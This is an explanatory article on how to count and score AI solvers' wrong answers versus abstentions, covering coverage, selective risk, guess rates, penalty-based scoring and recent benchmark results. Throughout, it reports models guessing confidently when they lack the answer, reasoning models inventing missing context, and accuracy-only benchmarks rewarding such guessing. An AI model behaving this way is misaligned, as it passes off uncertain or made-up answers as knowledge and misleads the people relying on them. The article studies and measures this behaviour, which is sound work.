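# Abstentions and wrong answers from AI solvers, and the human review each requires

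## Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. People use such models to look up facts, write software and, increasingly, prove theorems. A model can fall short on these tasks by giving a wrong answer or by replying that it has no answer, which researchers call abstaining. A "solver" is a model, or a larger system built around one, that takes in a problem and returns a solution.

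OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with a single indisputable answer. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained, meaning it gave no specific answer, on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%.

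o4-mini's accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is two points higher. Over the whole test, it gives about 90 more correct answers and about 2,100 more wrong ones. Anyone who chose a model by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini without learning about the extra wrong answers.

Two other tests show the same contrast. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed duplicates and faulty answer keys from SimpleQA and kept 1,000 questions. GPT-5 Mini attempted 40.4% of them, answering 17.3% of the full set correctly and 23% wrongly. o4-mini attempted 96.5%, answering 23.0% of the full set correctly and 74% wrongly. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about named entities, two small open models both scored 38.80% on whether their responses matched the subject, but one hallucinated on 30.00% of the questions and the other on 58.67%.

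Accuracy is still the usual score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade each response as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it partial credit. A few tests subtract points for wrong answers, but under the usual scoring an abstention and a wrong answer both get zero.

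### Coverage, selective risk and guess rate

Coverage and selective risk, two of the measures that separate wrong answers from abstentions, are older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that can decline to sort an input. They described a trade-off between coverage and accuracy, in which a classifier answers fewer cases and gets a larger share of those right. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write such a system as two functions. The function f gives an answer for every input x, and the function g gives 1 to release that answer or 0 to reply "don't know". Coverage is the average of g, and selective risk is the average error over only the released answers.

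For a test with c correct answers, w wrong ones and a abstentions, this comes down to counting:

- coverage = (c + w) / (c + w + a), the share of all problems that the solver answers
- selective risk = w / (c + w), the share of its answers that are wrong
- guess rate = w / (w + a), the share of the problems it did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining

The guess rate comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), where researchers at the testing firm Artificial Analysis call it the "hallucination rate". Their version has a fourth class for partially correct answers, such as "25" where the key has "24.8", which count in the denominator but not the numerator. SimpleQA has no such class, so the simpler formula is enough.

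| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |
| Guess rate | 33% | 99% |

Someone deciding how far to trust an answer needs the selective risk, which is the share of a solver's given answers that are wrong. The guess rate is how often a solver answers anyway when it lacks the right answer. A solver can have a lower guess rate than another and still have a high selective risk. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini guesses a third as often as o4-mini, but more than half of the answers it gives are wrong.

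That gap widens as problems get harder. If a solver has accuracy A and guess rate G, it gives wrong answers on G(1 − A) of the problems, and its selective risk is G(1 − A) / (A + G(1 − A)). If G is one third, a solver that gets 80% of the problems right has a selective risk of about 8%. The risk rises to 54% at 22% accuracy and 86% at 5%. These figures are not forecasts, because a real solver's guess rate may well change with difficulty. But a solver that is cautious enough for easy problems can still give mostly wrong answers on hard ones.

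None of the three numbers is enough to judge a solver. A solver that abstains on every problem has a guess rate of zero but is useless. The numbers also don't measure over-abstention, which is abstaining on problems the solver would have got right. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini left 52% of problems blank and would presumably have got some of them right, but the published figures cannot show how many.

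Measuring coverage also requires knowing how many problems a system tried, which outsiders can't tell if the developer announces only those the system solved. Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this in its evaluation on the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős by fixing the set of problems in advance and reporting every result.

### What counts as an abstention

The simplest abstention is a statement such as "I don't know". Systems for hard problems, such as those in research mathematics, also abstain in other ways.

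In early 2026 Google's mathematics agent Aletheia attempted FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the experts consulted judged that the agent had solved six, though they disagreed about Problem 8. According to InfoQ (2026), Aletheia printed "No solution found" or ran out of time on the other four.

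A run that ends with no output counts as an abstention whatever the cause. ProofCouncil, an agent that attempted the second batch of FirstProof problems, submitted nothing for one of the ten because its connection to OpenAI's models kept timing out (*ProofCouncil*, 2026). Such an abstention is less informative than a considered "no solution found", since the agent might have been able to solve the problem, but nobody will mistake it for a proof. That mistake is possible when a timeout leaves faulty output. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that a timeout fault apparently corrupted at least four calls by Momus, a system from Princeton, and that one sign was output with disclaimers inserted by the coordinating program.

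A partial result also counts as an abstention if the solver labels it as partial. In Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, the keyword "sorry" marks a step that still lacks a proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) tested a rival system, Aristotle, by having it translate a paper on an Erdős–Graham problem into Lean. After 40 hours, Aristotle delivered 751 lines with two "sorry" gaps, which its own report described as the paper's deepest content. *LeanMarathon* rightly treats the run as a failure, but a person who picks up the file can see exactly where the missing work lies. The same argument in ordinary prose would be a wrong answer if it hid the two gaps.

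Some developers specify how a solver should report its result. The prompt in *Discover and Prove* (2026) forbids guessing and requires the solver to state whether its solution is complete or partial. In *Maestro* (2026), which concerns another system for formal proofs, a solver that fails chooses a code for the reason: it is stuck, the statement may be false, it needs a stronger hypothesis, or its software environment is blocking it. These problems call for quite different help. The system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) saves the failed attempt and asks the user what to do next. In contrast, OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in the second FirstProof batch ruled out abstaining with the words "do not return until a complete proof is achieved".

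A refusal differs from an abstention in that the solver declines a request because it is not allowed to fulfil it. The field uses these terms more loosely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of safety or privacy. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) puts "does not know", refusals and vague replies into a single class, "not attempted". Grouping them distorts a count of human work, because a specialist can take up a problem the solver could not solve, whereas a refused request needs someone to decide whether the rule should apply. The SimpleQA figures are probably little affected, because trivia about award winners gives a solver little reason to refuse.

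Hedged answers count as answers if they commit to something. One SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. Wei and colleagues grade a response as incorrect if it names Weghorst but adds, while expressing uncertainty, that van Dijk scored too, because the doubt does not cancel the false claim. Haas and colleagues tightened the treatment of lists by counting a response as not attempted if it offers several candidates and settles on none, so that a model cannot gain by giving every guess it has.

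Some cases do not fit these categories. Kalai and colleagues themselves call the split into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", because errors differ in size and uncertainty comes in degrees. ProofCouncil's results show how much a borderline case can matter. Referees accepted six of its submissions, rejected two and found partial progress in another, which needed major revision. The missing submission is the tenth. If the partial one counts as wrong, the guess rate is three in four. If it gets its own class, as Jackson and colleagues would classify it, the rate is two in four. Aletheia's guess rate on the first batch was zero, taking the majority view of its six proofs. The batches held different problems, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two systems. Both score 60% on accuracy, but only ProofCouncil submitted proofs that referees rejected.

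### The pipeline around the solver

In many systems for hard problems, the solver passes its answer to a verifier, a model or program that looks for mistakes, before release. Nature, in its coverage of the second FirstProof batch, uses "harness" for a system in which one chatbot answers and another checks, often over several rounds. Aletheia also has a reviser, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how it cycles repeatedly through all three components. If the answer passes, the pipeline releases it. If it never passes, or if the solver abstained, the case can go to a human reviewer. Later work then builds on released answers, as when another proof cites a lemma or another program calls a function, and it inherits any error the verifier missed.

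Deferral is the pipeline's decision to pass a case to a person or to a stronger model. It can follow either an abstention or an answer. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) distinguish deferral from abstention. Their model picks from a fixed list of options and assigns each a probability. If "I don't know" is one of the options, the model learns in training when to choose it. Deferral happens afterwards, when the application that called the model withholds every answer whose probability is below a threshold the application sets. On their test sample, the model is right 81.5% of the time if the application accepts every answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the application keeps 56.0% of the answers, and 97.4% of those are right. These figures imply that about 61% of the withheld answers are also right.

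A verifier can have the same effect without any threshold on the solver's confidence. In *Theoria* (2026), a solver answered all 185 problems in a test and got 155 right, so its coverage was 100% and its selective risk 16%. The verifier then certified 105 answers, 97 of them right and 8 wrong, which lowered the pipeline's coverage to 57% and its selective risk to just under 8%. Of the 80 answers the verifier declined, 58 were right, so a person reviewing them would mostly be confirming correct answers. From the outside, all 80 look like problems the system could not solve, although the solver had answered every one.

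Whether a wrong answer is worse than an abstention depends on who has to deal with it and when, so the flat statement in OpenAI's post that "errors are worse than abstentions" will not hold for everyone. If a solver factors a large number wrongly, a checker can multiply the factors and reject the answer in a moment. An abstention on a problem that only a handful of specialists understand may take weeks of one specialist's time, or it may take no one's time if the problem is left unsolved. A long proof with a subtle gap can take a referee days to check. If no referee reads it, the burden falls on whoever builds on the theorem, perhaps years later.

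## The cost rule for abstaining, and the scores built on it

If we know how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, we can calculate when a solver should abstain. The calculation comes from early work on character-reading machines. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to a machine's errors, its rejections (characters it declined to identify) and its correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Chow (1970) worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. Researchers now call the resulting decision rule Chow's rule.

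### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. If a solver's answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

points. That beats the 0 points for abstaining only if p > λ/(1 + λ), and this fraction is the threshold. When a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns (λ = 1), the solver should answer if it is more likely right than wrong.

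Someone who starts from a target confidence t can turn the formula round and set the penalty at λ = t/(1 − t). That is 1 point at 50%, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. (The 2025 OpenAI paper on hallucination prints the 75% penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The penalty also determines how many correct answers are lost for each error prevented. Borderline answers at a 90% threshold are correct nine times in ten, so withholding ten of them prevents one error and loses nine correct answers. At a 50% threshold, withholding ten borderline answers prevents five errors and loses five correct answers. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a physics paper that uses Chow's results, concludes that, in general, the first rejections remove the most error and later ones remove progressively less.

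Different papers use different scales for the same rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets a cost c for withholding an answer, which gives a threshold of 1 − c. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t for a correct answer and subtracts t for a wrong one. With a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Dividing both by 0.15 converts them back to 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of about 5.7 for a wrong one.

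### When abstaining has a cost too

An abstention often leaves someone worse off, if only the person who then has to take up the problem, and scoring it at 0 ignores that loss. If each abstention instead loses b points, the solver should answer when p(1 + λ) − λ > −b, so the threshold falls to (λ − b)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the threshold is 75% if abstaining has no penalty and 50% if it loses 1 point. The threshold reaches zero when the penalty for abstaining equals the penalty for an error, and at that penalty or higher the solver should always guess.

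In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) derive a more general version, with separate values for releasing a right answer, releasing a wrong one, withholding a right one and withholding a wrong one. The threshold depends only on the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of releasing it, here λ − b, and the gain from releasing a right answer instead of withholding it, here 1 + b. It equals the first gain divided by the sum of the two.

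Both costs are measured in units of one correct answer, which matters a lot for hard problems. Suppose a correct proof would save a hundred days of specialist work and a wrong one would waste five days of a referee's time. Then λ is 0.05, and the solver should submit anything with a better than 5% chance of being right, even if abstaining is free. This assumes the referee always finds the error. If a wrong proof can be accepted and spoil later work, λ could be many times higher.

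### Two models rescored

Both models in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison can be rescored from the published counts for any penalty λ per wrong answer. Per hundred questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26λ and o4-mini scores 24 − 75λ. At λ = 1, their scores are −4 and −51.

o4-mini, which almost always guesses, leads only if λ is below about 0.04. A user with so low a penalty would want to see any answer with a better than 4% chance of being right. Charging for abstentions helps o4-mini, since it makes hardly any, but the charge has to be steep. At λ = 1, it takes the lead only when an abstention costs more than 0.92 points, almost as much as an error.

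### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the special case in which wrong answers and abstentions both lose no points, so the threshold is zero. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the solver believes about the question, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right and "I don't know" is never counted as right.

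In their 2025 paper for OpenAI, the authors argue that the usual tests keep encouraging models to guess, even while other techniques reduce guessing, because developers use accuracy scores to choose models and training methods. Web search does not remove this incentive, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search fails. The authors also expect little benefit from additional hallucination tests as long as the best-known benchmarks continue to reward guessing.

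The proof is sound but covers only an ideal test-taker. It cannot establish that benchmark scores are a main reason why real models guess, because that depends on how companies develop their models. The same industry produced gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA.

### Open-rubric tests

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) proposes telling the solver the penalty for a wrong answer. Candidates for the JEE, India's engineering entrance exam, already know when they decide whether to guess that wrong answers lose marks, as candidates for the American SAT once did. The paper calls a question "open rubric" if it states how errors and abstentions are scored, and would add such statements to existing benchmarks instead of building new ones. The instruction can announce a penalty of t/(1 − t) for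 errors or, equivalently, a reward of t for abstaining if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

In February 2026 they tried this on four models with the full SimpleQA test. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. The table gives points per hundred questions, without the safeguard and with it.

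| | Rubric not stated, λ = 0 | Rubric not stated, λ = 1 | Rubric stated, λ = 0 | Rubric stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, by between 3 and 13 points, so a developer who looked only at that number would drop it. When the question states the rubric, the safeguard helps every model at both penalties. Part of this improvement comes from the design. At λ = 0 the instructions forbid abstaining, so the authors changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers. They would reply that such a switch is possible only when the rubric is stated.

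The comparison without the safeguard is more telling. At λ = 1, stating the rubric raised Grok 4 from 2 points to 22 and GPT-5 from 5 to 18, with smaller gains for the other two. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not adjust enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Every model ran on default settings, without equalising cost, so the scores do not rank the models.

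They also reran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Without a rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When the questions included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini was nearly unchanged at 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

The rerun also gives a rough measure of over-abstention. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62% more of the questions and got about 6% more of them right. If its other answers stayed much the same, about 9% of the answers it had withheld were correct. Giving the withheld answers is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.1.

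### Risk–coverage curves

A penalty score measures a solver at a single setting. If the solver attaches a confidence to each answer, a tester can vary the confidence threshold and plot selective risk against coverage to get the risk–coverage curve.

Two imaginary solvers each answer ten problems. Solver A gets six right and Solver B gets seven. The tester ranks each solver's answers by confidence and keeps only the top two, then the top four, and so on.

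| Answers kept | Coverage | A: wrong | A: selective risk | B: wrong | B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 1 | 25% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 2 | 33% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 3 | 30% |

B gets more problems right, but A's confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are right. B is the better choice for someone who needs an answer to every problem, and A is better for someone who can accept answers to half of them.

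The area under the curve is the selective risk averaged over every level of coverage, and lower is better. If A makes its first error on its sixth answer and B on its second, filling in the steps between the rows gives areas of roughly 0.14 for A and 0.28 for B. A does much better on this measure, although B has the higher accuracy. The area gives 10% coverage the same weight as 90%, but a real pipeline runs at one setting or a few, so the part of the curve near those settings is usually more informative.

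Many solvers decide for themselves when to abstain, so each supplies a single point rather than a curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why comparing such points can mislead. One solver answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers over the whole test and the second gives more correct ones, but we can't tell from this which is better at choosing when to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

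They solve this by comparing the solvers at matched coverage. The tester raises the threshold on the adjustable solver until it answers the same share of questions as the fixed one, then compares selective risk. Even without confidence scores, this method limits how well o4-mini could do against gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 48% of the questions with a selective risk of 54%. At the same coverage, o4-mini's selective risk could be no lower than 50%, because it has only 24 correct answers per hundred questions and would be giving 48 answers. To match gpt-5-thinking-mini, it would need 22 of those 24 correct answers to be among its 48 most confident.

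Zhang and colleagues used the method on TruthRL, a training scheme that gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Over nine pairings of models and question sets, the trained models had an average selective risk of 26.9%. At the same coverage, the original models averaged 31.3% when they abstained on questions where their repeated answers differed in meaning by more than a threshold.

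The trained models chose when to abstain about as well as the external threshold did. About 84% of their abstentions fell on questions the original models had got wrong, compared with 85% for the threshold. The remaining difference in selective risk came from improvements in the trained models' answers. A lower selective risk, even at matched coverage, is therefore not proof that a model is better at judging when to abstain.

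### Whether solvers can estimate their chances

Chow's rule assumes that the probability p is known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that p is usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates of p contain errors.

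The rule works even if the solver's estimates are somewhat imprecise. With a threshold of 80%, a solver should answer whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%, so its estimate only has to fall on the correct side of 80%. But the estimates have to separate good answers from bad ones. Calibration, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, does not guarantee this. As Subramani and colleagues observe, a solver that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

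Stating a threshold does not supply the missing estimate, and models may not even apply the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 scored below zero. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have raised it. In a separate test, the models were given the probability that their answer was correct and still barely responded to the threshold.

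It is unclear how far this carries over to the strongest models. The four in the Nature paper responded to the threshold, but too weakly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models penalties of up to 100 points (equivalent to a 99% threshold), and Moon describes their response as partial.

One response is to leave the threshold out of the prompt and apply it to the model's answers afterward. Moon asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was true. Moon then adjusted the probability the model gave to "true", using questions with known answers, and released only answers whose adjusted probability was above the threshold. Coverage now fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The gains were modest. The filter scored about 18, 5 and 1 points per hundred questions at the three thresholds, while a perfect filter would have scored about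 47 at each.

The adjustment also has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia set and applied it to a set about less popular subjects, the filter scored below zero at the 75% threshold. In another trial, 200 questions with known answers were enough to lift the score above zero at that threshold, but 100 were not. Needing that many questions is a serious obstacle in research mathematics, where a FirstProof batch has ten problems.

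### The solver that always abstains

A program that abstains on every problem scores 0, which beats many capable models in the tests above. At λ = 3, a solver that gets 70 of 100 problems right and 30 wrong scores −20, but most people would still prefer it to a program that always abstains.

If a wrong answer really does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the negative score is correct, and using all of that solver's answers unchecked does more harm than good. But that score applies only to releasing every answer, and the same solver can score above zero if its answers are checked first. In *Theoria*, the solver's 155 right and 30 wrong answers score −115 at λ = 9, while the 97 right and 8 wrong answers that its verifier certified score +25. At λ = 1, releasing everything scores higher, 125 against 89. The verifier blocks 22 errors but also withholds 58 correct answers, so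 it raises the score only when λ is above about 2.6.

The zero also depends on abstaining carrying no penalty. If each abstention loses 0.3 points, the program that always abstains scores −30, and the solver with 70 right answers is ahead. For a problem that people badly want solved, such a penalty is more realistic than no penalty. If people can't agree on the penalty, reporting coverage beside the score at least shows when a program always abstains.

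### Whose penalty to use

No single λ suits every use. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up the meaning of an acronym, which does little harm, with misstating how much weight a lift can carry. Yet many schemes use one fixed penalty. *TIAR* (2026) notes, for example, that TruthRL's rewards set the threshold at 50% regardless of how hard the questions are.

Open rubrics answer this by asking the same questions at several stated penalties. The 2025 OpenAI paper argues that the penalties can then be arbitrary or even random, since one model can score best at all of them. If the penalty is hidden, a model that frequently abstains scores best at some penalties, and one that rarely abstains scores best at others. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore do well on open-rubric tests and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary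 request.

Subramani and colleagues instead average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, after rescaling so that a perfect confidence estimator scores 1. This means no one has to choose a penalty, but the average is hard to interpret because a useless estimator that always reports 50% still scores 0.75. Weighting every threshold equally is also a choice about which uses matter.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects to penalty scores in general because they depend only on the response given, and not on how the model spreads its uncertainty. Suppose two models each put 40% on the right option of a multiple-choice question, but one puts nearly all the rest on wrong options and the other puts 39% on "I don't know". Burns's score subtracts the probability of the wrong answers from that of the right one, then multiplies the result by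 one minus the probability of "I don't know". The first model gets −0.19 and the second +0.12. This may be useful for diagnosing a model, but it requires a short list of options with a probability for each, which a proof does not have. Whoever receives the output also gets only one response, and has to deal with that one.

For most purposes, publishing separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions is enough. Each user can then apply their own λ and b.

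## How often current models guess and how often they abstain

Artificial Analysis publishes enough results from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall, to recover these separate counts for several current models. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets one attempt at every question, without tools such as web search. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which is the penalty score with λ = 1.

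Guess rates on this test vary widely. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Both ran at high effort; the effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The firm's articles from that autumn give 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

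The number of wrong answers a user would see also depends on accuracy, which is (N + G)/(1 + G) for a net score N and a guess rate G. Carbon's net score is 54, so its accuracy is about 59%. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.1, which has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, and GPT-5.5, which had the highest on version 1 in April 2026. For those two, the firm published accuracy and net score, and the wrong answers are accuracy minus net score.

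| Model and effort | Test version | Guess rate | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 1.1 | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 1.1 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 1.1 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 1 | 86% | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |

Fable 5.1 guesses on more than two thirds of the questions it fails, but it fails only 32 of every 100, so it gives 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. A solver with 20% accuracy and a guess rate of 27.5% would also give 22 wrong answers, but only 20 right ones. A solver with 95% accuracy could guess on 90% of its failures and still give no more wrong answers than Carbon.

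The guess rate can rise when a solver improves. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to the ten questions in a hundred that it now abstains on, it would still give 22 wrong answers, but its guess rate would reach 100%. This affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the guess rate a weight of 5%. Based on the rounded figures above, replacing one abstention with a correct answer would slightly lower Fable 5.1's combined score on those two components.

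The choice between Carbon and Opus 5.5 depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Per hundred questions, Opus gives about seven more correct answers than Carbon and about thirteen more wrong ones. If abstentions score zero, Opus is the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one.

Argon has a guess rate of only 4%, but it must have left roughly half or more of the questions without a full answer. It is not among the three highest net scores on the leaderboard, which are 54, 48 and 46, so its own net score is at most 46. With that score and a 4% guess rate, it can have answered no more than about 49% of the questions correctly. In September 2026, on version 1, Artificial Analysis listed an even lower guess rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, so a low guess rate alone is not a good reason to choose a model for hard questions.

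### Why published figures disagree

News reports often mix up the net score and the guess rate. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, citing its net score of 54. Carbon has the highest net score, but Argon has a lower guess rate.

The two versions of the test also produce different results. Version 1 had 6,000 questions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had already published, and added new ones. Most models' net scores fell as a result. Removing a question that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its guess rate, which excludes correct answers. But the new questions can change both numbers, and the firm advises against comparing results from the two versions directly.

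On version 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guess rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which was also slightly more accurate. Both models answered the same questions, so the drop reflects a real change in behaviour. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not good evidence that OpenAI's models have started guessing more again, because Artificial Analysis had introduced version 1.1 by then.

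OpenAI publishes its own, far lower "hallucination rate". According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the rate as 4.2% and, a few hours later, as 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same edit. OpenAI said the revised numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. The 2% and 51% rates for Astra measure different things, although both show it improving on its predecessor. Readers therefore need to know the questions and the denominator behind each hallucination rate before comparing them.

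Guess rates have not fallen steadily across the industry. When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The following April, GPT-5.5 set the record for accuracy but guessed on 86% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* compared this with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 17% for Grok 4.20. These models were on sale at the same time, so the differences probably come more from how each company trained its model than from what was technically possible.

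A second test of recall shows a smaller contrast between two OpenAI models. Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark includes a set of Wikipedia-based questions that its makers chose because they were difficult for simpler models. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that GPT-5 declined 13.3% of them and the older o3 declined 1.9%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. Over the full set, that works out to about 56% right and 31% wrong for GPT-5, and 57% right and 41% wrong for o3. By abstaining more often, GPT-5 avoided about ten wrong answers per hundred questions and lost about one right answer. It still guessed on about 70% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

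### Questions that nobody could answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model abstains there because of a gap in its own knowledge. Other questions cannot be answered as written. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" cannot be answered without the dog's weight. Passing the question to a stronger solver or a specialist would not help, because only the owner can supply her weight.

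Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. They sorted the datasets into six situations:

- the answer is unknown to anyone
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
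- the asker's intention is unclear

The mathematics and science problems come from existing tests, with everything before the final question deleted. The paper's main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Making models larger had almost no effect. The models rarely abstained on answerable questions, so they mostly erred by answering when they should have abstained.

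The study also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with ordinary versions of the same underlying models. Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, where their training should have helped most. They often invented the missing context and gave a definite answer, sometimes after expressing doubt in their working. Letting them reason for longer generally raised accuracy on answerable problems but made abstention worse.

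These results matter for hard problems because the systems that attempt them rely heavily on reasoning. But the mathematical questions in AbstentionBench are faulty rather than difficult. How well a solver detects a missing number in a word problem may not predict how well it detects a gap in its own proof of a hard theorem.

Later work suggests that the effect of reasoning training depends on what the prompt says about abstaining. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and ran it on AbstentionBench before and after. They used two prompts, one that explicitly covered abstaining and an ordinary one that did not mention it.

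| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on mathematics | 46.6% | 67.2% |
| Recall, prompt mentions abstaining | 59.5% | 49.9% |
| Recall, ordinary prompt | 38.7% | 45.2% |

The mathematical training made the model worse at recognising unanswerable questions with the abstention prompt, but better with the ordinary prompt. The abstention prompt helped by about 21 points before the training and by about 5 points after it.

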